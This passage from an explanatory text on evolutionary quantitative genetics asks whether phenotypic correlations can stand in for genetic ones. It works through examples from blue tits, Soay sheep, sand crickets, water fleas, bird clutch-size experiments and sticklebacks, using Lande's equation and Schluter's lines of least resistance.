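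The formula helps explain why high heritability in the skeletal traits was not enough. The weight on r_A is the product of h_x and h_y, so one low value makes it small. With illustrative heritabilities of 0.1 for colour and 0.6 for bone length, the weight is 0.24 on the genetic correlation and 0.60 on the environmental correlation.

Brommer and Kluen (2012), in *Exploring the genetics of nestling personality traits in a wild passerine bird*, studied behaviour in the same species in south-western Finland. Over three years they measured 2,896 nestlings from 271 broods. They paired nests whose oldest chicks were two days old, matched the chicks by weight, and tossed a coin to decide whether the heaviest chick stayed or moved. When the oldest chicks were 16 days old, the researchers put each chick in a paper bag and picked the bags in random order. They held each chick on its back and counted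 its struggles for ten seconds (twenty in the first year), treating chicks that struggled less as more docile. They then timed 30 breaths. Finally, they measured the chick's legs, head, wings and tail, and scored its aggression during handling from 1 to 5.

The researchers analysed the results with a pedigree model, also called an animal model. Parents and offspring share half of their genes, as full siblings do on average, and half-siblings share a quarter. The model estimates the genetic variances and covariances that best explain how resemblance rises with relatedness across the family tree. It separately estimates how much variation comes from the nest where a chick hatched and the nest where it grew up. To estimate a genetic correlation, the model compares one trait in a bird with another trait in its relatives, for example to test whether aggressive chicks have less docile relatives.

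Heritability was 0.29 for aggression, 0.17 for breathing rate and 0.16 for docility. The correlations were as follows.

| Pair of traits | Phenotypic correlation | Genetic correlation (standard error) | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression and docility | −0.46 | −0.75 (0.12) | 0.043 |
| Aggression and breathing rate | −0.28 | −0.50 (0.15) | 0.15 |
| Breathing rate and docility | 0.37 | 0.43 (0.21) | 0.81 |

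In all three pairs, the visible and genetic correlations have the same sign, and the genetic correlation is stronger. Brommer and Kluen interpret this pattern as inherited sensitivity to stress, with some chicks breathing fast and freezing when handled while others fight. Part of the link between aggression and docility may also come from the scoring, since struggling affects the scores on both tests.

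For the first pair, the formula gives a genetic contribution of about 0.21 × (−0.75), or −0.16, roughly a third of the phenotypic correlation of −0.46. The rest implies an environmental correlation of about −0.39. The genetic and environmental correlations have the same sign here, whereas they had opposite signs in Hadfield's birds, so the phenotypic correlation has the same sign as the genetic one even though heritability is low.

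Brommer and Kluen conclude that phenotypic correlations describe the genetic ones satisfactorily overall but significantly underestimate the one between aggression and docility. The evidence for that underestimate is weak. A joint test of all three pairs of traits found no significant difference between the phenotypic and genetic correlations (p = 0.16), and the p-value of 0.043 for aggression and docility is not remarkable as the lowest of three.

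### Surveys of many traits

Two experiments on one species cannot show how often the substitution works. Cheverud's comparison used published estimates, and in 1991 John Willis, Jerry Coyne and Mark Kirkpatrick objected that most of these came from laboratory animals, which live in more uniform conditions than wild ones.

*Comparison of Genotypic and Phenotypic Correlations* (Sodini, Kemper and colleagues, 2018) summarizes the surveys that followed. In 1996 Derek Roff found that visible and genetic correlations agreed best for morphological traits, such as the size and shape of body parts, and less well for behaviour and for life-history traits, such as lifespan and age at first breeding. The average difference between the two correlations, ignoring sign, ranged from 0.24 to 0.46. Loeske Kruuk and colleagues repeated the analysis in 2008 with newer and larger studies and found a difference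 of about 0.25.

In 2011, Ned Dochtermann surveyed published animal studies, looking only at behaviour. Pairs of behaviours with a high phenotypic correlation usually had a high genetic correlation too (r = 0.86), but the two correlations differed by 0.27 on average. Dochtermann concluded that a phenotypic correlation reliably indicates the direction of the genetic correlation but is a poor guide to its size. His data covered only 13 species, most of them domestic or kept in laboratories, so Willis's objection applies to them too. Dalos (2022) cites a later survey that also found general agreement between the phenotypic and genetic levels.

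Sodini and colleagues then ran a much larger test on people. They took 108,035 British participants in the UK Biobank, a health research database, and split them at random into two halves. They studied 17 traits, which form 136 pairs. They classed ten of the traits as morphological, including height, weight and grip strength. The other seven included blood pressure, reaction time and a neuroticism score. Because the participants were unrelated, the researchers used DNA instead of a pedigree. They measured how strongly each of many common single-letter DNA differences was associated with each trait. Two traits have a positive genetic correlation when the DNA differences that go with higher values of one also tend to go with higher values of the other. The researchers compared the phenotypic correlations from one half with the genetic correlations from the other, so that chance features of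 a single sample could not create a match.

The visible and genetic correlations matched very closely, with a correlation of 0.96 or 0.97 between the two sets, depending on which half supplied which set. The average gap was 0.06 and the largest was 0.24. High heritability cannot explain this agreement, because the heritabilities averaged only 0.20. The environmental correlations must therefore have resembled the genetic ones, as Cheverud had expected, and the researchers found that they did (r = 0.90 to 0.96). Some of this resemblance may be an artefact, because the method detects only common DNA differences and counts the effects of rarer ones as environmental.

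This test was probably easier to pass than a field study would be, for two reasons. The list of traits includes near-duplicates, such as left and right grip strength, whose correlation is bound to be high at both levels. The researchers also removed the effects of age, sex and testing centre before comparing the correlations. Without that step, the average gap rose to between 0.06 and 0.20, depending on the group of traits. A field biologist often does not know an animal's age or where it grew up. Sodini and colleagues add that their non-morphological traits do not represent life-history traits, for which earlier surveys had found the poorest match.

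Other human data show a similar pattern. *The Genetic Architecture of Biological Age in Nine Human Organ Systems* compared measures of how old each organ system seems for a person's age. The measure for muscle and bone had a genetic correlation of 0.40 and a phenotypic correlation of 0.38 with the measure for the liver, but 0.35 and 0.19 with the one for the lungs. In *Korea4K*, a study of 4,157 Koreans, most pairs of traits had genetic and phenotypic correlations of the same sign. One of the two exceptions was waist size and creatinine, a waste product of muscle, and the study suggests that shared environmental factors may be the cause.

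### How much of the mismatch is chance

Genetic correlations are hard to estimate precisely, and sampling error alone can make an estimate differ from the phenotypic correlation when the true values are equal. If the errors follow a bell curve, the average gap from noise alone is about 0.8 times the standard error, so a standard error of 0.34 would be enough to produce Dochtermann's gap of 0.27 without any real difference. Roff and Kruuk both suggested that sampling error could explain their gaps, and the fall to 0.06 in a sample of more than 100,000 people supports this explanation.

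In *Evolutionary relationships between metabolism and behaviour require genetic correlations*, Crespel, Lindström and colleagues (2024) crossed 12 male and 12 female zebrafish to make 36 families and raised about 800 offspring. They measured each fish's metabolic rate at rest and at maximum effort, along with its length, growth, swimming speed, risk-taking and sociability. Fish with a higher metabolic rate were longer, grew and swam faster, took slightly more risks and were slightly less sociable. Only the link between maximum metabolic rate and length was statistically significant at the genetic level, with a correlation of 0.96.

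Crespel and colleagues concluded that selection on metabolic rate would also change growth-related traits but would be unlikely to change swimming or behaviour. They judged phenotypic correlations to be a useful guide to the direction of genetic correlations but a misleading guide to their size. Across 16 pairs of traits, the phenotypic and genetic correlations were themselves correlated at 0.73, and each increase of 0.1 in the phenotypic correlation went with an average increase of 0.16 in the genetic one.

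The data are too noisy to support much of this. For example, the genetic correlation between resting metabolic rate and distance swum was 0.45 with a standard error of 0.39, which is compatible with either no genetic link or a strong one. The standard errors average 0.38 over the 16 pairs, so chance alone should produce an average gap of about 0.31 between the genetic and phenotypic correlations. The actual average gap is about 0.27, if the two phenotypic correlations that the paper describes only as absent count as zero. The slope of 1.6 is also uncertain, because the paper's test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.4, so the true slope could be 1. Twenty-four parents are too few to estimate genetic correlations between traits of low heritability with much precision, and the study leaves open whether the substitution fails for metabolism.

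Comparing phenotypic and genetic correlations is similarly difficult in guppies. *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* followed 399 fish from a three-generation pedigree and timed how long each took to leave a dark shelter. Slower, shyer fish were more likely to be alive at 15 to 16 months. The correlation between emergence time and survival was 0.19 at the phenotypic level (95% interval 0.00 to 0.38) and 0.40 at the genetic level (0.05 to 0.69). These intervals overlap too much to establish that the two correlations differ.

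The substitution is therefore best supported for body measurements, where even the older surveys found good agreement. For behaviour it usually gives the right sign, and most of the reported error in size could be due to chance. It is least safe for life-history traits and for traits that depend heavily on feeding or parental care, such as plumage colour. Hadfield's result is harder to attribute to noise than a difference in size would be, because the genetic correlations had the opposite sign and the experiment found that the shared nest had hidden them.

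### The decline of the dark sheep

The Soay sheep of St Kilda vary in coat colour as well as in horns. According to *Vitamin D status predicts reproductive fitness in a wild sheep population*, there are about three dark sheep to every light one, and selection on the flock can be severe, since more than 60% of the sheep may die in a bad winter. The difference in colour comes from a single DNA letter, G or T, in the gene *TYRP1*. OMIA's *Coat colour, brown, TYRP1-related in Ovis aries (sheep)*, an entry in a catalogue of inherited animal traits, reports that sheep with two T alleles are light and those with one or two G alleles are dark.

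The proportion of dark Soay sheep fell, although their visible traits gave reason to expect a rise. Dark sheep are larger than light ones, size is heritable, and larger sheep are fitter. Gratten, Wilson and colleagues (2008), in *A Localized Negative Genetic Correlation Constrains Microevolution of Coat Color*, traced the decline to other genes near *TYRP1* on the same chromosome. The G allele tends to be inherited with alleles of these genes that increase size and reduce fitness.

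The harm is hard to see because dark sheep can be either GG or GT, while light sheep are TT. The review *Genetics of the phenotypic evolution in sheep* reports that GG and GT lambs are both heavier at birth than TT lambs, but that GG sheep are less fit than GT sheep. With three dark sheep to one light, and random mating, the two alleles are about equally common and a third of the dark sheep are GG. Suppose, as an invented example, that GG sheep have a fitness of 0.9 and that GT and TT sheep have a fitness of 1. Half of the G alleles are in GG sheep, so the average fitness of their bearers is 0.95, against 1 for T alleles. After one generation, G falls from 50% to 48.7%, and the proportion of dark sheep falls from 75% to 73.7%. In this example, dark coats become rarer even though most dark sheep are as fit as light ones.

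Observers were misled here for a different reason than with Hadfield's blue tits. The correlation between dark wool and large size is genetic, so a biologist who assumed this would have been right. The mistake was to infer higher fitness from larger size. Size and fitness are positively correlated across the flock, but the alleles near *TYRP1* that increase size also reduce fitness. A genetic correlation is an average over many loci, so even a perfect estimate of the one between size and fitness could have given the wrong prediction for coat colour.

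Linkage is also less permanent than pleiotropy. When a sheep makes eggs or sperm, paired chromosomes exchange segments, and an exchange that falls between *TYRP1* and a harmful allele nearby would separate the dark allele from it. If that happened in 1% of eggs and sperm, half of the association would remain after 69 generations, far longer than biologists have studied the flock. The association may be fairly recent. The Molecular Ecologist's *Domesticated genes gone wild* (2013) describes evidence that two coat variants now doing well on St Kilda probably came from domestic flocks. Interbreeding brings in long stretches of chromosome, so a colour allele that arrived this way would have brought nearby alleles with it.

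Solar Daily reports that a team led by Shane Maloney of the University of Western Australia proposed a different cause for the decline. They argued that dark coats absorb more sunlight and so save food energy in the cold, an advantage that shrinks as the North Atlantic warms. This could well contribute to the decline. But GG and GT sheep both have dark coats, so the linked genes, rather than sunlight on the wool, explain why GG sheep are less fit.

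Coat pattern, which depends on the gene *ASIP*, is misleading in another way. Sheep with two copies of the gene's "self" allele are uniformly coloured. *Selection and microevolution of coat pattern are cryptic in a wild population* found that these sheep have lower lifetime fitness, mainly because fewer survive early life, although the survivors breed better than other adults. The self allele became more common between 1985 and 2008 even though uniformly coloured sheep became rarer.

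The self allele can spread while uniformly coloured sheep become rarer if more sheep carry a single copy. For example, if a flock of 100 has 6 uniformly coloured sheep and 36 others with one self allele, 48 of its 200 alleles are self. If those numbers later change to 5 and 42, there are fewer uniform sheep but 52 self alleles. Someone counting only coats would wrongly conclude that the allele was disappearing.

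## Hidden trade-offs in crickets and water fleas

Life-history theory deals with how organisms divide their resources between growth, reproduction and survival. It assumes that food used for one purpose is unavailable for another, so a female that puts more into eggs has less left for keeping herself alive. Optimality models need such limits, since without them the best phenotype would breed at the maximum rate and never die. The textbook passage *Trade-offs May be Revealed by Patterns of Genetic Variation* explains why one might expect individuals that reproduce early to die early. Yet in many populations the animals that reproduce most also live longest. A biologist who took this pattern at face value would conclude that reproduction does not shorten life, or even prolongs it.

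### Houses and cars

In 1986 Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong explained the puzzle by comparing animals to households. A family with a fixed income that buys a more expensive house has less to spend on a car. But across a town, families with more expensive houses also tend to own more expensive cars, because they have higher incomes. An animal's income is the food it acquires, and its budget is how it allocates that food.

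Suppose that an individual acquires an amount of resources T, puts a fraction B into reproduction and uses the rest for survival. Its investments in reproduction (R) and survival (S) are

R = BT and S = (1 − B)T

If T and B vary independently, the covariance between the two investments across the population is

cov(R, S) = b(1 − b)Var(T) − Var(B)(t² + Var(T))

where b and t are the averages of B and T. To derive this, start from the rule that a covariance is the average of the product RS minus the product of the two averages. Because B and T are independent, the average of RS is the average of B(1 − B), which is b(1 − b) − Var(B), times the average of T², which is t² + Var(T). Subtracting b(1 − b)t² leaves the formula. Differences in acquisition contribute the positive term, because a well-fed animal can invest more in both. Differences in allocation contribute the negative one.

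Suppose the resources an animal acquires (T) average 10 units, and the fraction it puts into reproduction rather than survival (B) averages 0.5, with a variance of 0.0025. If T and B vary independently and the variance of T is 4, the covariance between the amounts put into reproduction and survival is about +0.74, a correlation of +0.59. If the variance of T is 0.25, the covariance is about −0.19, a correlation of −0.60. The two populations have correlations of opposite sign even though every animal in both faces the same trade-off. In either population, an animal with 10 units that raises B from 0.5 to 0.6 moves one unit from survival to reproduction.

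The covariance changes sign when Var(T) is about 1, where the standard deviation of T is 10% of its average, the same percentage as for B. So when animals split their resources roughly evenly, the sign depends on whether acquisition or allocation varies more relative to its average.

### Flight muscle or eggs

The sand cricket, *Gryllus firmus*, is useful for testing this model because researchers can weigh the two organs that draw on the same food, the flight muscles and the ovaries. Some females have long wings and large flight muscles. Others have short wings and cannot fly, but they start laying earlier and lay more eggs. Even among long-winged females, those with heavier flight muscles tend to have lighter ovaries. Most long-winged females break down their flight muscles within two weeks of becoming adults and use the material to make eggs.

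King, Roff and Fairbairn (2011), in *Trade-off acquisition and allocation in Gryllus firmus*, tested the model on these crickets because biologists had often cited it but rarely tested it properly. King's doctoral thesis, *Genetic and phenotypic variation in resource acquisition and allocation* (2010), gives the details. King raised crickets from 63 families of half-siblings on unlimited food until they were adults, then put the females on one of three diets: unlimited food, a ration chosen to halve the mass of the ovaries, or barely enough to survive for 20 days. After seven days she preserved up to ten females per family on each diet, and later weighed their flight muscles and ovaries.

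Pooling the three diets increases the differences in acquisition. Leaving out females that have started to break down their muscles reduces the differences in allocation. According to the model, both steps should make the correlation between muscle and ovary mass more positive.

| Diet | Correlation, all females with some flight muscle | Correlation, only females with intact flight muscle |
|---|---|---|
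| Lowest ration | −0.63 | −0.02 |
| Middle ration | −0.67 | −0.13 |
| Unlimited food | −0.57 | −0.03 |
| All diets together | −0.31 | +0.31 |

Both predictions held in samples of 4,148 and 2,481 females. When King took both steps at once, females with heavier flight muscles also had heavier ovaries, so the trade-off was no longer visible.

The model's formula accounted for 94% of the variation in covariance among the eight groups, but this somewhat overstates how well the model fits. King estimated acquisition by adding up the energy that went into the two organs, so part of the agreement follows from arithmetic. The crickets also broke one of the model's assumptions, because females that acquired more put a smaller share into flight (r = −0.46 across all diets). The formula ranks the groups well, but with the averages and variances implied by King's figures, it gives a slightly negative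 covariance for the one group whose correlation was positive. The shift in allocation probably explains this difference. Long-winged females on unlimited food had about a third more flight muscle than those on the lowest ration but four times the ovary mass, so both organs grew even though the share going to flight fell.

A later experiment on another cricket species, reported in *How resource acquisition influences the detection of trade-offs* (2025), found no such effect of acquisition. Researchers gave male Australian field crickets a continuous range of diets, then resampled the data to imitate populations with different distributions of acquisition. They found trade-offs, most clearly between immune function and traits that matter after mating, but the strength of these trade-offs did not vary systematically with the distribution of acquisition. The researchers suspect that trade-offs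 are hard to detect because animals divide their resources in several stages.

A male might first divide his food between body maintenance and reproduction, then divide the reproductive share between song and sperm. If males differ greatly in the first division, those that favour reproduction can have both more song and more sperm. The formula still applies, with the reproductive budget in place of T. The experiment is therefore evidence against food intake as the usual reason trade-offs stay hidden, but not against the model's logic.

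### When the genes for acquisition vary

Trade-offs can stay hidden even when a genetic analysis removes environmental effects like those of diet in King's experiment, much as cross-fostering removed the effect of shared nests in blue tits. David Houle showed this in *Genetic Covariance of Fitness Correlates* (1991). Chang, Moiron and colleagues (2023), in *What is the meta-analytic evidence for life-history trade-offs...*, summarize his result as showing that mutation and selection alone can produce positive genetic correlations if more genetic variants affect acquisition than allocation.

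More genes may affect how much food an animal acquires than how it divides that food, because finding, catching and digesting food takes most of the body, and mutations in a great many genes can make an animal worse at it. Selection removes these mutations, but new ones keep arising. The formula for cov(R, S) also holds when T and B stand for inherited tendencies, so if families differ mainly in T, the genetic correlation between reproduction and survival is positive. Even then, food that an animal uses for reproduction can't also be used for survival. A positive genetic correlation therefore does not show that the trade-off is absent, although a negative one can be good evidence that it exists.

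King's crickets fit this account in several respects. The heritability of total acquisition was between 0.41 and 0.52 depending on diet, higher than for any other trait she measured, even though selection should favour the best acquirers and use up the variation. The families that acquired most on one diet also did so on the others, with genetic correlations of at least 0.95. Mutations that are harmful on every diet would produce this pattern.

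The genetic correlation between flight muscle and ovary mass was −0.40 on the lowest ration, −0.50 on the middle one, and −0.20 on unlimited food, where it was too weak to distinguish from zero. When King compared the shares of energy that went to flight and reproduction, the genetic correlation was between −0.67 and −0.69 on all three diets. Shares of a single total tend to correlate negatively by arithmetic alone, so these values probably overstate the trade-off. Still, a biologist who had weighed organs only in well-fed crickets could have concluded that there was no genetic trade-off. King cites a sharper change in seed beetles, in which Messina and Fry (2003) found a genetic correlation that was significantly negative when food was short and significantly positive when it was ample.

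Water fleas, which are small freshwater crustaceans, pose the problem in a more extreme form. They can reproduce by cloning, so a researcher can raise many copies of each genotype in the same conditions and attribute consistent differences between clones to their genes. In *Big houses, big cars, superfleas and the costs of reproduction*, Reznick, Nunney and Tessier (2000) discuss Ken Spitze's "superfleas", clones that seemed to do better than others all round. They regard them as the strongest empirical challenge to the idea that reproduction always has a cost.

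A superflea could be a clone with few harmful mutations, as on Houle's account, or it could be a specialist in good conditions. Suppose that one clone gathers 12 units of food a day in a rich pond and 4 in a poor one, while another gathers 9 and 6. The first clone can both breed more and live longer than the second when food is plentiful, but it is at a disadvantage when food is scarce. The sand crickets showed no such reversal between diets. To test for one in water fleas, researchers would have to compare the same clones at several food levels, because a single comparison in rich conditions would give the same result under either explanation.

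### Surveys of the evidence

In a 2022 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier results) of 193 studies of animal behaviour, Haave-Audet and colleagues found that behaviours associated with more reproduction also tended to be associated with better survival. If hidden trade-offs were rare, surveys of many species should find negative correlations between the two on average. They found no sign of a trade-off even within individuals, perhaps because an animal's own food supply changes over time.

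Chang and colleagues collected 1,356 genetic correlations between life-history traits in animals, excluding humans and domestic species. Environmental differences should matter less at the genetic level. Of these correlations, 543 linked survival to growth, body size, speed of maturing or fertility. They averaged 0.19 (95% interval 0.06 to 0.31), and those between survival and fertility averaged 0.22. The average correlation among traits other than survival was not clearly different from zero.

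The correlations vary so widely around this average that Chang and colleagues would expect 95% of similar studies to fall in a range from strongly negative to strongly positive. They found no clear evidence that small, imprecise studies had distorted the average, but a model that allowed for this lowered it to 0.11, with an interval that included zero. The data therefore give little support to a general negative correlation, and they do not establish a general positive one.

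About nine-tenths of the survival estimates came from laboratories, where animals usually have unlimited food, and Chang and colleagues excluded studies of starved animals. Both could make trade-offs harder to detect. Biologists disagree about how laboratories affect acquisition. Douglas Glazier argued in 1999 that uniform conditions reduce the differences between animals, and his literature review found negative correlations more often in the laboratory than in the field. Chang and colleagues found a slight tendency in the other direction, but had too few field estimates to draw a firm conclusion. Laboratory animals may differ less in how much food they find but more in how much they eat when food is unlimited, so the effect could easily vary between species.

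### Measuring the curve for an optimality model

To predict the best clutch size for a bird, a modeller needs to know how much each extra chick reduces the parent's survival. Plotting survival against clutch size across a wild population can mislead the modeller if well-fed birds both lay more eggs and survive better. The curve then slopes upwards, and the model will predict that the best clutch is the largest a bird can physically produce. This prediction is wrong because the modeller used the wrong trade-off, regardless of whether selection can reach the optimum.

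Experiments can correct this. Edward and Chapman (2011) explain that researchers can reveal costs of reproduction by assigning animals to groups at random and changing how much each group reproduces. Random assignment gives each group a similar mix of good and poor foragers. In birds, researchers usually move chicks between nests, so that some parents have more chicks to feed than they hatched and others have fewer.

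*No evidence for a trade-off between reproduction and survival in a meta-analysis* compared the two kinds of evidence across 30 bird species, using 58 experimental results and 20 from unmanipulated nests. It expressed brood size as a proportion of the species' average clutch. In the experiments, an increase equal to one average clutch lowered the parents' odds of surviving to the next year by about 24%. In unmanipulated nests, a clutch larger by the same amount was associated with odds about 47% higher. Van Noordwijk and de Jong's explanation predicts this pattern. Part of the positive association could also arise because birds already close to death lay fewer eggs.

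In the experiments, however, each additional chick lowered a parent's odds of survival by only about 5%, and the interval around that estimate included zero. Consider a bird that raises four chicks a year and has a 50% chance of surviving each year. It can expect two breeding seasons, counting the first, and eight chicks. If it raised five chicks a year, its chance of survival would fall to 48.8%, and it could expect 1.95 seasons and 9.8 chicks. By this calculation, the bird should raise more chicks than it does. The researchers' own projections gave similar gains for many combinations of clutch size and survival, and they concluded that parental survival does little to limit clutch size within a species.

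The calculation counts every chick as equally valuable. But parents with an enlarged brood may feed each chick less, which harms the chicks, and may breed less well in later years. The researchers acknowledge such effects, and cite field studies in which the most common brood size was the best one only after all the harms had been combined. Adding chicks after hatching also spares the mother the effort of laying the extra eggs. An optimality model that included only parental survival could therefore be wrong even if the effect on survival were measured perfectly. The experiment could also overestimate the harm, because adding chicks can push parents beyond anything they would attempt naturally, and an extra chick may do more harm there than within the normal range.

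Experiments of this kind also provide no information about inheritance. Reznick argued in 1985 that a relevant test of life-history theory must deal with genetically based trade-offs, and moving chicks between nests does not. His criterion suits a biologist who wants to predict how a population will respond to selection. But a modeller who wants to find the optimum needs to know what would happen to a given bird if it raised one more chick, and an experiment shows this more directly than a genetic correlation does.

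The two kinds of evidence can conflict even when both are correct. Suppose extra chicks shorten a parent's life, but birds differ genetically mostly in how well they find food. Selection for larger clutches would at first favour the best foragers, and average survival would rise along with clutch size. Once most birds carried the alleles for good foraging, further increases in clutch size would have to come from allocating more resources to reproduction, and survival would begin to fall.

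## Deflected responses to selection in sticklebacks

Female sand crickets that inherit heavier flight muscles tend to inherit lighter ovaries, so selection for flight should also reduce the number of eggs. The breeder's equation cannot predict such side effects because it handles one trait at a time. In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande published a version for any number of traits, which predicts that genetic correlations will often turn a population away from the direction selection favours. Whether this has shaped the evolution of real species is harder to show. The best-known evidence comes from sticklebacks, small spiny fish that have repeatedly moved from the sea into lakes.

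### Lande's equation

The equation is

Δz = Gβ

Δz is a list of the changes in the trait averages over one generation. Each entry in β, the selection gradient, is the amount by which relative fitness (an individual's fitness divided by the population average) rises when the corresponding trait increases by one unit and the other measured traits stay the same. As a vector, β points in the direction in which relative fitness rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of that rise. G, the G matrix, has the traits' additive genetic variances on its diagonal and their additive genetic covariances everywhere else.

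For two traits, the equation stands for two lines of arithmetic:

Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

In the first line, G₁₁β₁ is the response of trait 1 to selection on trait 1, and G₁₂β₂ is its correlated response to selection on trait 2. With a single trait, only the direct response remains, and the equation becomes the breeder's equation, where β is the selection differential divided by the trait's variance.

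Take two traits with the following G matrix.

| | Trait 1 | Trait 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trait 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Trait 2 | 0.8 | 1 |

Because both variances are 1, the genetic correlation is also 0.8. Suppose selection favours an increase in trait 1 and, half as strongly, a decrease in trait 2, so that β = (1, −0.5). Then

Δz₁ = 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = 0.6

Δz₂ = 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.3

Trait 2 rises although selection favours lowering it. This happens because most individuals with high values of trait 1 also have high values of trait 2, and the advantage of high trait 1 outweighs the disadvantage of high trait 2.

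If selection against trait 2 were a little stronger, at −0.8, the two effects would cancel and trait 2 would not change. Johnston, Chen and Josephs (2022), in *Taking quantitative genomics into the wild*, suggest that genetic correlations may explain why heritable traits in wild populations often stay the same even though selection seems to favour a change.

Marchini, Sparrow and colleagues (2014), in *Impacts of genetic correlation on the independent evolution of body mass*, produced this kind of standstill in the body mass of mice. For 14 generations, they bred two lines for a longer tibia (shinbone) relative to body mass and a third line at random as a control. They weighed and X-rayed the mice in the selected lines at eight weeks to choose the next parents. The selection gradient was positive for tibia length and negative for mass, but the genetic correlation between the two traits was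 0.40 in one line and 0.48 in the other. The selected lines evolved tibiae 9 to 13% longer than those of the control mice, but their body mass did not differ from the controls.

When the researchers set the genetic covariance to zero in Lande's equation, it predicted a 20 to 30% larger gain in tibia length and a loss of more than a fifth of body mass. With the covariance included, the equation predicted almost no change in mass, which is what happened. It overestimated the gain in tibia length, predicting 18% and 13% in the two lines of mice from the second generation on, when both gained about 10%. A biologist who saw only the steady body mass might have concluded that it was already at its optimum.

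### The route to an optimum

Such deflections matter for the phenotypic gambit only if they last. Suppose that average fitness has a single peak and falls away from it in all directions as a bell curve with a variance of 10. The selection gradient on each trait is then the trait's distance from its optimum divided by 10, so it shrinks as the population approaches the peak.

With the G matrix above, additive genetic variance is greatest, at 1.8, for the combination in which both traits rise or fall together. It is only 0.2 for the combination in which one trait rises as the other falls. These are the eigenvalues of the matrix, and selection along either direction produces a response exactly parallel to it. Each generation, the population closes 1.8/10, or 18%, of its distance to the optimum in the first direction and 2% in the second, so the distance halves in about 3.5 generations in the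 first and 34 in the second.

The direction with the most additive genetic variance is called the genetic line of least resistance, or g_max. If a population starts with both traits at 0 and the optimum is at 4 for trait 1 and −2 for trait 2, it first evolves in a direction close to g_max, then gradually turns toward the optimum.

| Generation | Trait 1 | Trait 2 | Angle between total change and g_max |
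|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 18° |
| 7 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 28° |
| 20 | 1.98 | −0.02 | 45° |
| 100 | 3.60 | −1.60 | 69° |
| At the optimum | 4 | −2 | 72° |

Trait 2 moves the wrong way for seven generations and takes about 20 to return to its starting value. Genetic correlations delay the population, but it still reaches the same optimum, as Lande showed in general. Change stops only where Gβ is zero. If G has no zero eigenvalue, meaning that there is some genetic variance in every direction, Gβ is zero only where β is zero, at the peak.

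That result requires, among other things, that every direction has some genetic variance and that there is only one peak. Some biologists doubt that the first condition holds for the scents of Australian fruit flies. If there are several peaks, a population tends to climb the one whose direction from its starting point is closest to g_max, and it may stay there even if another peak is higher.

The peak must also stay still. If it moves by 0.02 units per generation in the direction with little variance, the population eventually trails it by 1 unit, because selection produces a response of 0.02 units per generation only at that distance. Average fitness is then about 5% below its maximum. If the peak moves at the same speed along g_max, the population trails it by 0.11 units, and average fitness is less than 0.1% below its maximum.

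### Measuring how easily a population can evolve

Hansen and Houle (2008), in *Measuring and comparing evolvability and constraint in multivariate characters*, turned Lande's equation into measures of how readily a population can evolve in a given direction. Their evolvability is the part of the response that lies in the direction of selection, divided by the strength of selection:

e(β) = βᵀGβ / |β|²

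|β| is the length of the arrow β, and the superscript T means β is written as a row, so the multiplication gives a single number. For β = (1, −0.5), the numerator is 1 × 0.6 + (−0.5) × 0.3 = 0.45 and the denominator is 1.25, so e is 0.36. Evolvability is highest along g_max, where it equals the largest eigenvalue, 1.8.

Evolvability averaged over all directions equals the mean of the trait variances, which is 1 here, and does not depend on the covariances. A genetic correlation that slows evolution in some directions must therefore speed it up in others, so its effect on a population depends on the direction of selection.

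This measure ignores the side effects of a response. Selection often will not tolerate them, as when a longer beak is an advantage only if the rest of the head stays the same. For such cases Hansen and Houle define conditional evolvability, the response in the favoured direction when stabilizing selection (selection against departures from an intermediate value) prevents change in every other direction. For a β of length 1, it is

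c(β) = 1 / (βᵀG⁻¹β)

where G⁻¹ is the inverse of G. For trait 1 alone, with trait 2 held constant, the formula reduces to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, compared with an ordinary evolvability of 1. This is also how much trait 1 changed in the example where selection on trait 2 was just strong enough to stop it moving. Averaged over all directions, conditional evolvability is 0.6 for this G matrix, but it would be 1 if the traits were uncorrelated. So correlations slow evolution on average when selection holds the rest of the organism in place, and not when the other traits are free to change.

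### Schluter's test

The table above suggests a way to detect deflected responses in nature. If populations first evolve along g_max and turn later, recently separated species should differ mainly along g_max. Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, tested three predictions: the angle between g_max and the difference between two species should be small at first, it should grow with time, and species that have diverged at a large angle to g_max should have changed less.

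Marine sticklebacks colonized the lakes and rivers of coastal British Columbia when these formed at the end of the last ice age. Some of their descendants eat plankton in open water, and others feed on the lake bottom. Schluter worked with the open-water species of Enos Lake on Vancouver Island. He caught wild adults, paired them at random, mixed their eggs and sperm, and raised the young of 67 families in aquaria. After three months he measured the parents and up to five offspring per family for body length, body depth, mouth width, and the number and length of the gill rakers, the comb-like projections that trap food inside the mouth. He log-transformed the measurements and corrected them for size, then estimated the G matrix from the resemblance between parents and offspring.

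A single direction, g_max, contained 71% of the additive genetic variance. At one end were slender fish with narrow mouths and many long gill rakers, and at the other were deep-bodied fish with wide mouths and few short ones. Schluter then compared the averages of many stickleback populations and found the main direction in which they differed, z. With g_max and z both scaled to a length of 1, the angle θ between them follows from

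cos θ = g_maxᵀz

which means multiplying the two entries for each trait and adding up the products. The sum was 0.95, so the angle was 18°. Two random directions in a space of five traits are usually far apart, at about 68° on average, and fewer than one random direction in 200 would fall within 18° of g_max.

Schluter repeated the comparison with published data on other vertebrates. He compared the medium ground finch of the Galápagos with ten other finches there, the song sparrow with nine relatives, and the collared flycatcher with the pied flycatcher. He also made two comparisons among North American mice of the genus *Peromyscus*. Because the flycatcher and mouse studies covered more than five traits, which would have made larger angles likely, he averaged their results over every possible set of five traits.

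The average angle across all the comparisons, including the sticklebacks, was 35° (standard error about 7°). This is well below the 68° expected by chance, although the angles varied widely and the flycatchers had diverged in a direction very different from g_max. Schluter used differences between species' proteins to estimate how long ago they had separated. Most of the smallest angles came from the most recent separations, as expected under the second prediction, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). The third prediction had stronger support, since species that had diverged at larger angles had changed less (p = 0.0005) and none had changed greatly in a direction far from g_max.

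The oldest pair in the data had separated roughly four million years ago. Schluter concluded that evolution had followed genetic lines of least resistance for at least that long, and took this as evidence that genetic variances and covariances constrain adaptation. He also found that the direction of greatest visible variation predicted divergence almost as well as g_max did, at an average angle of 36° from the direction of divergence. Visible correlations can therefore probably stand in for genetic ones in rough comparisons like this.

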